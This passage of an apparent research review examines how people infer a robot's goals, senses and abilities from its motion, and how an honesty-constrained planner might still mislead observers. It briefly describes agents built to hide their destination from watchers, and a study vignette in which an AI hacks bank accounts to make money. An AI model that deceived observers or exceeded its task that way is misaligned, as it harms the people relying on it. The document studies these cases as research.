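Thellman and Ziemke write in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that the difficulty of judging what a robot knows from its perception is a significant and unique problem in social robotics. They measured this difficulty with 155 participants in *Do You See what I See?* (2020). In the study's videos, a humanoid robot watches someone put a ball in one of two baskets. A curtain then closes in front of the robot, and the ball silently moves to the other basket. The researchers tracked participants' eyes to see which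 of the robot's arms they looked at before the robot pointed to a basket.

When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at an arm in time expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, they were split: 6 of 10 expected it to know that the ball had moved. In another version, the baskets made distinctive sounds behind an opaque curtain, and all 8 people who looked in time apparently expected the robot to have worked out the new location by ear. (The paper gives these as looks toward the left arm, which by its own coding would mean the opposite. Its discussion makes clear that this is a slip.)

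People seem to start by assuming that an agent has human senses, but not always. The split over the transparent curtain is a reason to doubt that everyone would expect a robot to notice a glass screen, although seeing through something isn't the same as noticing it's there. The numbers are also very small, because most participants didn't look at either arm in time.

Watching the robot improved people's predictions. When it repeatedly showed senses unlike a person's, the share of correct predictions rose from 26 percent on the first trial to 64 percent on the second, then stayed around 70 percent. Telling people about its senses in advance had a less certain effect. People who were told were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the rest. The difference wasn't significant overall, but it was for the robot that could see through opaque curtains. Thellman and Ziemke conclude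 that verbal information might not help much, but with only 74 predictions in total, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit.

#### Showing what it can't do

A robot can also show people its limits through movement. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a planner that does this for tasks where the robot's hand gets stuck, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. The planner keeps the hand in place and moves the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction the hand would have gone. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises while the hand stays on the cup. The robot makes this motion three times, moving quickly on each attempt and more slowly on the way back.

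The researchers showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. When the robot used the new movements, 95 percent ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60 percent when it repeated its failed action. People also got better at identifying why it had failed, with the average rank of the correct explanation improving from 3.0 to 2.0 out of five. That average understates how well they did, because another explanation, that the robot wasn't strong enough, was also reasonable.

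The robot already knows that the cup won't move and is only acting out the effort, but people form a more accurate belief because they can see it strain. Kwon and colleagues say that their method can't express a failure of perception. The robot in the glass-screen example couldn't use the method anyway until it had discovered the screen.

### The same behavior from a person and a machine

A planner can't safely assume that people interpret a robot's behavior as they would a person's. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, gave 59 people in Hong Kong identical short dialogues. Some replies didn't fit, such as "You ate so healthily" to someone who had eaten fried chicken all day. Half the participants believed a person had written the replies, and the rest believed an AI companion had.

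When the replies supposedly came from the AI, people classified 455 of the odd ones as misunderstandings and 634 as irony. For the human, they classified 177 as misunderstandings and 842 as irony. Irony was the most common interpretation in both cases, so people credited the AI with intentions, but less often than the human. Brain recordings were consistent with this, since a response linked to reinterpreting a literal meaning was weaker for irony attributed to the AI.

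If the same is true of movement, an exaggerated reach that looks like a hint from a person could look like a malfunction from a robot. The viewers who suspected that a widely swinging dot was heading for neither goal may have reacted similarly. This difference between people and robots would be a problem for observer models fitted to judgments of human actors, because viewers would also consider error as an explanation for the robot's behavior and give it a higher prior than they would for a person.

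People sometimes credit a machine with more foresight than a person. In a story used in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated, from 0 to 100, the extent to which the AI and the user could each have foreseen the outcome. The average was 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user.

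Participants mainly credited foresight to whoever had chosen the method, rather than generally expecting more of it from an AI. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had ordered the hacking reversed the earlier pattern, rating the AI 51.9 and the user 81. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, its rating was 69.3, almost the same as when it chose only the method (68.9).

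A robot usually chooses its own method, so someone watching the simulated kitchen robot knock over the "Wet Floor" sign might well have assumed that it knew what would happen. They could then conclude that it didn't care whether anyone slipped, when it didn't know what the sign was for. This extrapolates from judgments about a crime in a written story, where the question of blame may also have influenced the ratings.

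### From one answer to the next

People also use what a machine has done to predict what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such predictions, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. They revised their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones, especially when the model had missed an easy question.

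People's predictions about what a model can do can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may use it for all of mathematics. She will then get more wrong answers from it than from the weaker model, which she uses only for arithmetic.

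To test real models, the researchers trained a small language model on the survey to estimate people's beliefs, then scored those beliefs against the answers of eight larger models:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's belief that the answer will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A higher α puts more weight on avoiding wrong answers. Each α corresponds to someone who uses the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99.

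At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 had the best average score (0.569, after rescaling to a maximum of 1). At the high-stakes 99 percent threshold, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. The 99 percent result is fragile because the differences are tiny and the beliefs are estimates. On another measure in the same paper, GPT-4 was still best at 95 percent and came last only at 99 percent. The models are also old, so the result is little evidence of how well people can predict current ones.

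MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), a news article about the study, says that people were much better at predicting other people's answers than those of language models. That claim rests on a small additional test with chemistry and logic questions, in which the human answers came from 15 people. When participants were confident that a person would answer correctly, the person usually did, but their confidence was less clearly related to whether a language model answered correctly.

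In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted how GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This is egocentric in a broad sense, since people used human choices as a guide to a machine's. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that people expected AI help to shorten tasks by 68.5 seconds on average, and that they misjudged how much time it saved in all four kinds of task and for both easy and hard ones.

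It isn't clear how far experience corrects such expectations. The MIT article suggests that people may improve as they use language models more. But according to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people still expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated after seeing evidence that they weren't. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that repeated use doesn't fully remove misjudgments. Thellman and Ziemke's participants learned quickly, but they had only one ability to learn about, and the robot demonstrated it on every trial.

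### How playing along preserves a mistake

If the watcher's expectations rest on a mistake about the robot, predictable motion will seem to confirm the mistake.

Suppose a robot can see behind a curtain through a ceiling camera, but a woman working with it is 85 percent sure that it can't. Someone moves a ball from the left basket to the right one behind the curtain, and she asks the robot to fetch the ball. She expects it to look in the left basket first. She thinks a robot would do this 95 percent of the time if it couldn't see behind the curtain, and 5 percent of the time if it could. If the robot does what she expects, she becomes 99 percent sure that it can't see there. If it goes straight to the right basket, her confidence falls to 23 percent.

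The planner satisfies both limits either way, because they apply only to beliefs about goals, and she knows throughout that the robot is after the ball. An engineer who tested the observer model against her reactions would find that it predicted them very well, because the robot never did anything that her mistaken picture couldn't explain. The mistake might matter only later, when she types a password behind the curtain. Someone who overestimates a robot's senses is in more physical danger. If a robot slows down at every corner because people find that reassuring, a colleague may conclude that it can hear her coming and step out in front of it somewhere else.

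The observer model can detect the problem only if it includes beliefs about what the robot perceives and can do. The planner could then limit false beliefs about these as well. A model that assumes the actor knows everything can't do this, just as it couldn't predict people's belief ratings in the food-truck experiment.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a virtual learner with a model of this kind. A person teaches it a rule by sorting cards into two bins, and the learner tracks which rules are still possible and what the teacher probably thinks it knows. It also considers that the teacher could be misled by focusing on examples that resemble the rule, or by expecting evidence that fits what she already believes. When her choice of cards suggests that she has overestimated its progress, the learner tells her. For example, it might say that she seems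 to want it to know the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

Callaghan and colleagues compared the full learner, which addressed the teacher's beliefs about it, with two simpler learners that didn't, though they also sometimes made two statements at once. In data from 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards after the full learner's two-part statements and rated its feedback as more useful (3.6, compared with 3.1 for each of the others). They weren't significantly more confident that they understood what the learner knew. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the teachers' beliefs about the learner had become more accurate, so the better teaching is only indirect evidence that the full learner corrected the teachers' mistakes.

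Most robots do not model what people believe about them. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) warns that people may assume they do. A person might then take a robot's silence as confirmation that she has understood it, because she expects it to correct any misunderstanding.

When a robot moves in a way that corrects an observer's mistake, its goal can become less clear for a moment. If the robot goes straight to the basket on the right, the woman who thinks it can't see behind the curtain may at first suppose that it wants something else there. A planner that limits only false beliefs about goals may therefore have the robot check the left basket first, which would leave her mistaken about what the robot can see.

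## Whether people ask why they are being shown something

The woman who sees the robot look in the left basket might wonder whether it did so for her benefit. The standard observer model treats each movement as a step toward the robot's goal, as if nobody were watching. People sometimes see a message in an odd movement, or suspect a trick. But when someone leaves information out, many people don't ask why. A fully strategic reader would assume that the other side chose what to show her, work out why, and draw a firm conclusion from the omission.

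### Doing a task and showing it

A cook making dinner washes her hands after touching raw chicken. If she is teaching a beginner, she may wash them more thoroughly than she needs to and make sure the beginner is looking. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use a similar example to introduce a model of teaching:

P(path | teaching the goal) ∝ P(goal | path)^k

The teacher imagines a standard observer and favors paths that would make this observer surer of the goal. The exponent k sets how strongly she prefers them. At k = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high k she almost always takes the clearest path. In the two-cup example, this preference leads to the wide swing.

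A watcher who knows that this is a lesson can ask which goal would have made a teacher choose this path. The two cups are equally far from the start, so with equal priors her log-odds are k times the standard observer's. If k is 2, she assigns A a probability of 0.98 after seeing the wide swing, while the standard observer assigns it 0.88. In this scene, k has the same effect on her judgments as a higher β or a tendency to over-react.

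People choose different paths when they have an audience. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. One goal lay above and to the right of the start, but moving right first also suited another goal, so moving up first was clearer. For two of the goals, people with a partner to show took the clearer path on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, a difference the model hadn't predicted.

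In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) tested 58 people on a grid of colored tiles. The participants knew which colors were safe and which cost points. Those who only had to reach the goal took efficient routes, while those who had to inform a partner went out of their way to step on several safe colors.

In another experiment with 80 people, green tiles threw the player two squares forward instead of one either three quarters or one quarter of the time, depending on the round. People who had to show a partner which rate applied jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on a red tile, where they would lose 10 points. A watcher can infer from a risky jump that the player expects it to work, but only by thinking about the player's intentions. When Ho and colleagues modeled a teacher whose watcher learns only from what the tiles do, the model predicted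 extra jumps but no extra risk.

#### Whether it helps to know that it's a lesson

New participants then watched these recordings. With the colored tiles, the odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high for a path made for showing as for a path made for doing. With the jumping tiles, the odds were more than twice as high. The researchers also told half the participants that their partner was trying to show them something. This multiplied the odds by only 1.14 with the colored tiles and made no detectable difference with the jumping tiles.

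So most of the benefit came from the path itself, and a robot may not need people to realize that it is communicating. But the experiments didn't measure how often people suspect a message on their own. Watchers who weren't told their partner's intentions may have guessed them, and nobody asked whether a path looked like a message.

*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the colored tiles, reports that the instruction also raised confidence by about 3.6 points out of 100. The increase showed no sign of depending on whether the path was really meant to teach. Telling people that a robot is showing them something could therefore make them surer of what they read into its ordinary movements.

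*Communication in Action* reanalyzes an experiment by Butler and Markman in which four-year-olds watched an adult place a magnetic block on some paper clips, either while tidying up or after saying "Look, watch this". The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Those who had heard the words tried harder to pick up clips with the new blocks, as though the adult had taught them something about all such blocks.

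### When a movement looks like a message

Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, asked people directly whether a movement was a message. Participants watched a dot that stood for an anthropologist walking around an island. She was either doing tasks or signaling to a helicopter overhead, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that she was signaling.

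The researchers' idea is that a good signal quickly shows that it has no practical purpose. They first measured this by how far a path departed from the shortest one:

rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to end / distance traveled)

The correlation between rarity and average ratings was 0.80 in a group of 30 people and 0.87 in a second group of 30. Repeating a movement raised the ratings even when the total distance stayed the same.

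By this measure, a complete reach to cup A with the wide swing has a rarity of only 0.17, because the hand travels 1.2 m instead of 1 m. A hand that moves out and back along the same line has a rarity of 1. Royka and colleagues also point out that some small inefficiencies only make a practical goal easier to see. An exaggerated reach may therefore still look like a reach for a cup, while a hand that goes back and forth looks like a signal.

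The island study probably overstates how readily people interpret behavior as a message, because participants were told that the anthropologist would be signaling in about half of the videos. Another 60 people saw the same paths without being told about signaling and had to suggest what she was doing. They didn't find this significantly harder for the odd paths than for the efficient ones. People with no reason to expect a message can apparently think of other explanations for odd paths.

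A study of hand movements gave stronger evidence. People watched a woman stop stirring a bowl, make a movement and go back to stirring, and they judged whether anyone else was in the room. Participants again knew that someone else would be there about half the time. When she repeated a movement that had no practical use, US participants inferred a second person 95 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ordinary movements such as wiping her hands. Among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, the figures were 79 and 32 percent.

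An audience also changes how people explain movements that seem to have no purpose. Without an observer, people often decide that the movement is its own goal. Royka and colleagues report that when an observer is present, people again consider that the movement might be a message. A robot that plans its movements around a person watching it always has an observer.

#### A detour with a hidden reason

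In a further test on the island, the same 12 paths appeared with and without lakes along their edges. The average rating was 4.64 without lakes and 2.99 when lakes explained the twists and turns. (In a replication, the ratings were 4.92 and 3.06.) People looked for a practical reason for the path's shape rather than just reacting to the shape itself, and they tended to see a message when they couldn't find one.

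A robot often moves for reasons that a person watching can't see. Suppose it is reaching for cup A, but a thin cable that only its wrist camera can detect is in the way, so it moves its hand toward cup B and back twice before it finds a way through. Someone who could see the cable would understand the movement, but a watcher who can't may think the robot is pointing at B, perhaps to tell them to take it. This is an inference from the two conditions that Royka and colleagues tested, neither of which included an obstacle that only the actor knew about.

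The extra-cost formula can't represent this mistake, because it uses only the hand's current position. But people rated this kind of back-and-forth movement as more communicative than the researchers' model did. The woman may also be right that the robot's goal is to get cup A for itself. A planner that limits only false beliefs about its goal would then stay within both limits, even though it had accidentally signaled her to take cup B.

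She could also take the detour as a deliberate sign of the robot's own goal. In the earlier example, a jug makes the robot start toward B, which lowers the log-odds for A by 1 before the rest of the movement brings them to 2. After the first part, a standard observer who can't see the jug gives B a probability of 0.73. If she can't see it either and thinks the robot is showing its goal, with a k of 2, she gives B 0.88. By the end she gives A 0.98, so her belief is less accurate than the standard observer's on the way but more accurate at the end. The robot could help by first making the obstacle visible, for example by lifting the cable or touching the jug.

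### Watchers who expect a trick

A watcher who thinks about the robot's motives may also decide that it is trying to fool her. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed agents that hide where they are going and compared them with an honest agent that always took an optimal route. They warned all 69 participants that the agent might try to hide its destination. Each person saw 38 partial paths, cut off after 25, 50 or 75 percent of the route, and estimated how likely each of three or five destinations was.

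After a quarter of the honest agent's path, people's accuracy was close to chance. Early in the path, people on average gave some false destination a higher probability than the true one, even though the agent was taking the best route to the true one. The algorithmic observer never favored a false destination with the honest agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that people were "presumably" expecting a false show, in which the agent first heads somewhere it doesn't want to go.

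Suspicion of this kind would be a serious problem for an honest planner. Suppose the watcher of the two cups thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the robot is feinting, which means moving exactly as an honest robot would if it wanted the other cup. After the wide swing toward A, she gives B a probability of 0.35, instead of the 0.12 she would give it if she trusted the robot. As long as she keeps that suspicion, no movement toward A can bring the probability below 0.30, so the planner can't meet a limit of 0.25. If she thinks a feint is more likely than not, a clearer movement toward A makes her more confident that the robot wants B.

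But the result doesn't require any suspicion. Suppose someone with no idea where the agent is going assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three destinations at random. On average, the true destination gets 0.33, and whichever false destination is rated more likely gets 0.43. If the researchers calculated their measure for each answer before averaging, random guessing would give a positive score of 0.10. Because accuracy was close to chance, guessing could account for much of the result. The researchers also note that optimal routes are easier for an algorithm to calculate than for a person.

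The study had no unwarned group watching the same honest paths, which would have helped to separate suspicion from guessing. The warning was also justified, since three of the four agents that participants watched were hiding their destination. People who work with an ordinary kitchen robot have much less reason to expect a misleading move.

### What people make of silence

People ask about the purpose of an odd movement, perhaps because they can see it. Missing information is much easier to overlook. Economists have studied this in situations where one side knows something and can choose whether to reveal it.

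Suppose a used ladder has a safety grade from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (like new), with all grades equally common. The shop selling it can show the grade or hide it, but can't fake it. If every shop hid its grade, buyers would expect a 3, so shops with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing theirs. A hidden grade must then be 1, 2 or 3. Buyers now expect a 2, so shops with a 3 show theirs as well. Buyers then expect a 1.5, so shops with a 2 also show theirs. Only the 1s stay hidden, so a fully strategic buyer assumes that a ladder with no grade shown is dangerous.

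This conclusion depends on buyers following every step of the reasoning. A buyer who never starts expects a 3 from a shop that says nothing, and one who stops after the first step expects a 2. Both think the ladder is better than it is.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. Receivers' choices were closely related to the beliefs they reported, so they weren't just choosing carelessly. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average those expectations were accurate.

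### Numbers that never appear

The receivers in that game had to think about another person's motives. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found a similar error when there were no motives to consider. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others if needed to reach three, and left out the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before starting.

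In one round, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the correct estimate was (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would say 130. The average answer among the 74 people in this group was 119.4. A control group of 38 saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average was 109.8. They had the same information but didn't have to think of the missing numbers themselves.

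Enke measured neglect of the missing numbers on a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 is averaging only the visible numbers. Across all eight rounds, neglect was 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the first group than in the control group. This average describes relatively few individuals, since in three versions of the task, 60 percent of people were best described by either 0 or 1.

People could probably have worked out the missing numbers if they had thought of them. An on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut neglect by about half. Neglect rose when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the missing ones were just as easy to infer. Someone following a busy robot may likewise have little attention left for what it isn't showing her. Six practice tasks with feedback didn't help, so the repeated feedback that matters in the disclosure game may not help in every setting.

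#### A planner that relies on silence

A planner could treat people as fully strategic readers and count on them to notice what it leaves out. Suppose one ladder in five is faulty, and a robot inspects each ladder and turns on a green light only next to the safe ones. The modeled reader sees no light next to a faulty ladder and concludes that it is faulty, so the planner predicts no false belief. A worker who doesn't think about the missing light still gives that ladder a 0.8 probability of being safe. If the honesty limits cover beliefs about ladders, her belief violates both limits.

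If only half the workers overlook the missing light, the average probability is 0.4. This satisfies the rank limit, even though half the workers would climb a faulty ladder.

Movement can also leave out information. If a robot always signals before passing on the left and never before passing on the right, a strategic observer who sees no signal will infer that it will pass on the right, but a pedestrian may think the robot hasn't decided yet.

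Neither study involved a robot. Jin and colleagues used a disclosure game, and Enke used an estimation task with numbers on a screen. People might notice a light that stays off more easily than a number that never appears, especially if they have seen the light come on many times. The ladder robot can avoid depending on workers to notice an unlit light by turning on a red light beside each faulty ladder, which gives strategic and unsuspecting workers the same information.

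## Which errors make an honest planner mislead people

A planner can be wrong about its watchers in many ways without misleading anyone on a particular path. To find which errors matter, an engineer can keep the path fixed and change the watcher. In the original two-cup example, the robot swings wide on its way to cup A. The modeled observer assigns cup B a probability of 0.12, so the planner meets both the rank limit and a level limit of 0.25.

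### One reach, eight watchers

The robot makes exactly the same reach in every row of this table.

| Watcher | Probability on false goals | Level limit of 0.25 | Rank limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | 0.12 | Met | Met |
| Expects an unreliable robot (β of 1 per meter instead of 5) | 0.40 | Broken | Met |
| Gives the movement 60 percent of its proper weight (b = 0.6) | 0.23 | Met | Met |
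| Gives it 40 percent (b = 0.4) | 0.31 | Broken | Met |
| Starts with a probability of only 0.31 for cup A | 0.23 | Met | Met |
| Starts with 0.31 for cup A and has a b of 0.6 | 0.40 | Broken | Met |
| Thinks the robot may want neither cup | 0.29 | Broken | Met |
| Misjudges the two routes | 0.73 | Broken | Broken |

Two errors can do harm together even when each is harmless alone. A watcher who gives the movement too little weight ends at 0.23, as does one who starts out expecting B. A watcher who makes both errors ends at 0.40.

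The watcher who considers "neither" starts with probabilities of 0.4 for each cup and 0.2 for neither. With likelihoods scaled so that the best path to a cup gets 1, the swing gets 0.37 if the robot wants A, 0.05 if it wants B and, by assumption, 0.2 if it wants neither. After the swing, her probabilities are 0.71 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.19 for neither. Her probability for B is lower than the model's, so an engineer who asked her only about B would conclude that the planner had been too cautious.

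The watcher in the last row sees a detour of 0.5 m for A and 0.3 m for B, when the real detours are 0.2 m and 0.6 m. She may be sitting at an angle that distorts the swing, or she may have overlooked an obstacle. She reasons correctly from what she sees, but her conclusion is further from the truth than anyone else's in the table.

### Why the rank limit survives some errors

Only the last watcher breaks the rank limit, and there is a general reason for this. With equal priors and correct route costs, the log-odds for the true goal over any false goal are

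b × β × (extra cost for the false goal − extra cost for the true goal)

Both b and β are positive, so their sizes can't change the sign. If the model ranks the true goal above every false one, so does the watcher.

This holds for any number of goals, and also for a watcher who moves only part of the way from equal priors to the Bayesian posterior, because she shifts every probability toward the same number without changing their order. But as the product of b and β shrinks toward zero, the watcher's belief in the false goal rises toward 0.5 with two cups, and her total belief in false goals rises toward 0.8 with five. A wrong β or a uniform under-reaction can therefore break a level limit while the rank limit holds.

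The under-reaction does have to be uniform. Suppose the hand drifts toward B in ten small steps, each of which changes the log-odds for A by −0.15, and then makes one large move worth +2. The total is +0.5, so the model gives B a probability of 0.38 and the rank limit holds. Suppose the watcher instead treats each step as a separate signal and weighs it by the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to guesses about cards. That curve exaggerates weak evidence and shrinks strong evidence, so she counts the ten small steps as −2.1 in total and the large move as only +1.5, and gives B a probability of 0.64.

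Three other errors can break both limits even if the watcher updates perfectly. An unequal prior adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which the movement may be too weak to overcome. A goal missing from the planner's list has no term in the formula, though the watcher may think it is the most likely one. Wrong route costs can change the sign of the difference in the formula.

A rank limit is thus safer for an engineer who can't measure β, but it guarantees less. A path that favors A by a single centimeter satisfies the limit, even though the model still gives B a probability of 0.49 and a slight prior expectation of B would reverse the ranking. The engineer could instead require a minimum gap in meters, for example that the detour for every false goal be at least 0.4 m longer than the detour for the true one. The planner can check this rule without knowing β, but how well it protects against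 a misleading prior still depends on how strongly people react.

### Errors that do no harm

If the watcher overestimates both detours by the same amount, her inference doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between them. If she expects a more reliable robot than the planner assumes, the planner is too cautious. With a β of 8, she would give B a probability of 0.04, and the robot could have taken a shorter path without misleading her. This could well happen, because people seem to expect others to choose more rationally than they actually do.

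Some errors offset each other. The watcher with a b of 0.4 breaks the level limit if she starts with equal priors, but if she starts with a probability of 0.69 on A, she ends with only 0.17 on B. Over-reaction helps when the movement points to the correct cup, but hurts when a jug forces the robot to start toward B. After the first part of that reach, a Bayesian gives B a probability of 0.73, and someone with a b of 1.5 gives it 0.82.

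Errors that offset each other can also mislead the engineer. Suppose a watcher starts with 0.31 for A and reacts to the movement as if β were 7. On the wide swing, she gives B the 0.12 that the model predicts. The engineer might conclude that the model is right and let the planner choose a shorter path, on which the detour for B exceeds that for A by only 0.25 m. The model predicts 0.22 for B there, which passes, but she gives it 0.28.

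### Strength of evidence and amount of harm

The next table shows separately how well researchers have documented each error and how much damage it does, again for the wide swing. The last two columns give the point at which each limit breaks if the rest of the model is right.

| Departure | Evidence that people do this | Level limit breaks if | Rank limit breaks if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β, or uniform under-reaction | Strong with cards, indirect with movement | b × β is below 2.75 per meter | Never |
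| Unequal priors | Strong | She starts above 0.71 for B | She starts above 0.88 for B |
| Goals missing from the list | Strong that it happens, weak on how often with real robots | The likelihood under "neither" is above 0.15 | It is above 0.74 |
| Misjudged routes or a poor view | Moderate, with one severe result for a robot arm | B's detour seems less than 0.22 m longer than A's | It seems shorter than A's |
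| Assuming the robot knows what she knows | Small effect in stories, very small samples with robots | As for misjudged routes | As for misjudged routes |
| Extra weight on early or late movement | Mixed, and nobody has isolated it in a reach | Part of the path misleads | Part of the path misleads badly |
| Suspecting a feint | Weak | She thinks a feint more than 17 percent likely | She thinks it more than 50 percent likely |
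| Overlooking what the robot leaves out | Strong in economics experiments, untested with robots | The plan relies on silence | The plan relies on silence |

The figures for "neither" assume the priors of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 used above.

Unequal priors and misjudged routes deserve attention first. The evidence for unequal priors is good, and people who work with a robot that usually fetches B could easily expect B with a probability above 0.71. The evidence on misjudged routes is thinner, but it includes the worst result for a planner designed to be clear. When Nikolaidis and colleagues showed people a robot arm whose path ignored their viewpoint, only 20 percent of guesses were right. Under-reaction has the largest experimental literature, but it can't break the rank limit on its own, and it would break the level limit on this reach only if people failed to use almost half the evidence.

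#### What nobody has tested

These thresholds are calculated, and no one seems to have tested them by giving a planner a level or rank limit, letting it choose its own paths, and measuring what people believed along the way.

The honest agent that Liu and colleagues tested alongside their deceptive ones comes closest to an honest planner that misleads people, since people misjudged it early in the path and the algorithmic observer didn't. But that agent was honest only in the sense that it took the best route, and it didn't have to keep false beliefs below a limit. The planner that Chandra and colleagues built did search against an observer model, but it tried to make the intended belief as strong as possible rather than to satisfy such a limit.

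Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues point out that two earlier teams used computed scores, rather than a user study, to check their methods for making motion legible.

### If the planner knows about the bias

A planner with an accurate model of people's errors may not mislead them less. Economists have studied a related question in the theory of persuasion. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's standard model, published in 2011, a sender decides in advance what information to reveal in each situation. The receiver knows this policy, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and does what seems best for her. The sender can't fake the information, but he can choose how much of it she sees, much as a robot can choose among several real paths to the same cup.

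De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, extend the theory of persuasion to receivers who make mistakes. Their method works whenever the receiver's belief depends only on the prior and the belief a Bayesian would reach. The sender can then plan with Bayesian beliefs and translate each into the belief the receiver will hold. Grether's rule meets this condition, and so does moving only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian belief.

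A bias can even protect the receiver. In one of their examples, a firm wants a customer to buy its product. Neither knows how well it suits her, but the firm can choose what she finds out, for example by designing a trial version. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that the product's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that keeping her money is worth 0.6. If she is Bayesian, the firm does best with a trial that shows only whether the value is above 0.2. Values above 0.2 average 0.6, so she buys when the trial shows one, but on average she gains nothing by buying. If she moves only halfway from her prior to the Bayesian answer, that result no longer persuades her. The firm has to raise the threshold to 0.4, and her average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.66.

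Some evidence suggests that modeling the bias makes a sender more effective. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, ran experiments with 400 online workers. They modeled a receiver who distorts probabilities and chooses noisily, taking better options more often by the same exponential rule as a Boltzmann-rational actor. This model explained the workers' behavior better than a perfectly rational Bayesian model did, and it produced a policy that worked better for the sender.

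#### A warning about fraud

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) compares a sender who knows the receiver's bias with one who wrongly assumes the receiver follows Bayes' rule. Its running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about fraud. Its numerical example is abstract but fits that setting.

A merchant can ship, check or refuse each order, and one order in ten is fraudulent. Compared with shipping, checking leaves her 4 better off if the order is fraudulent and 1 worse off if it isn't. Refusing leaves her 54 better off if it is fraudulent and 51 worse off if it isn't. So she should check if the chance of fraud is at least 20 percent but below 50, and refuse if it is 50 percent or higher. The marketplace most wants her to refuse and least wants her to ship.

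If the marketplace assumes merchants follow Bayes' rule, it flags one order in five, including all the fraudulent ones. Half the flagged orders are fraudulent, so a Bayesian merchant would refuse any flagged order. The table shows the average gain per order for two biased merchants.

| How far the merchant moves from her prior toward the Bayesian answer | Marketplace assumes Bayes' rule | Marketplace knows her bias |
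|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the way | 0 | 0.33 |
| One third of the way | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A flag raises the first merchant's estimate of the chance of fraud from 10 percent to only 18, so she ships anyway. A marketplace that knows her bias knows it can never get her to refuse an order. It flags fewer orders, 60 percent of which are fraudulent, and this raises her estimate to 20 percent, just enough to make her check.

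The mistaken marketplace's flags move the second merchant to 23 percent, which is enough to make her check. The informed marketplace has worked out that weaker warnings are enough, so it flags more orders, only 40 percent of which are fraudulent, and she wastes more effort on checks. Either marketplace can therefore leave a merchant worse off than the other would.

Pan and colleagues also prove that with this type of bias, persuasion never leaves the receiver worse off than having no information. If a merchant discounts every flag but still acts on one, the full evidence supports acting even more strongly. The guarantee doesn't cover people who over-react. A merchant who moves twice as far as she should would go from 10 to 22 percent after a flag that justified only 16. She would then check, and lose 0.2 on average each time.

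In both rows of the example, the merchant also gains more from the flags that leave her belief further from the truth. The first merchant does better when she thinks a flagged order is 20 percent likely to be fraudulent and the true figure is 60 percent than when she thinks it is 18 percent likely and the true figure is 50 percent. Under an honesty limit, the more useful warning would count as the worse one. A planner that knows the bias therefore still needs a limit on false belief, but that limit doesn't guarantee that people will benefit.

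#### Information in installments

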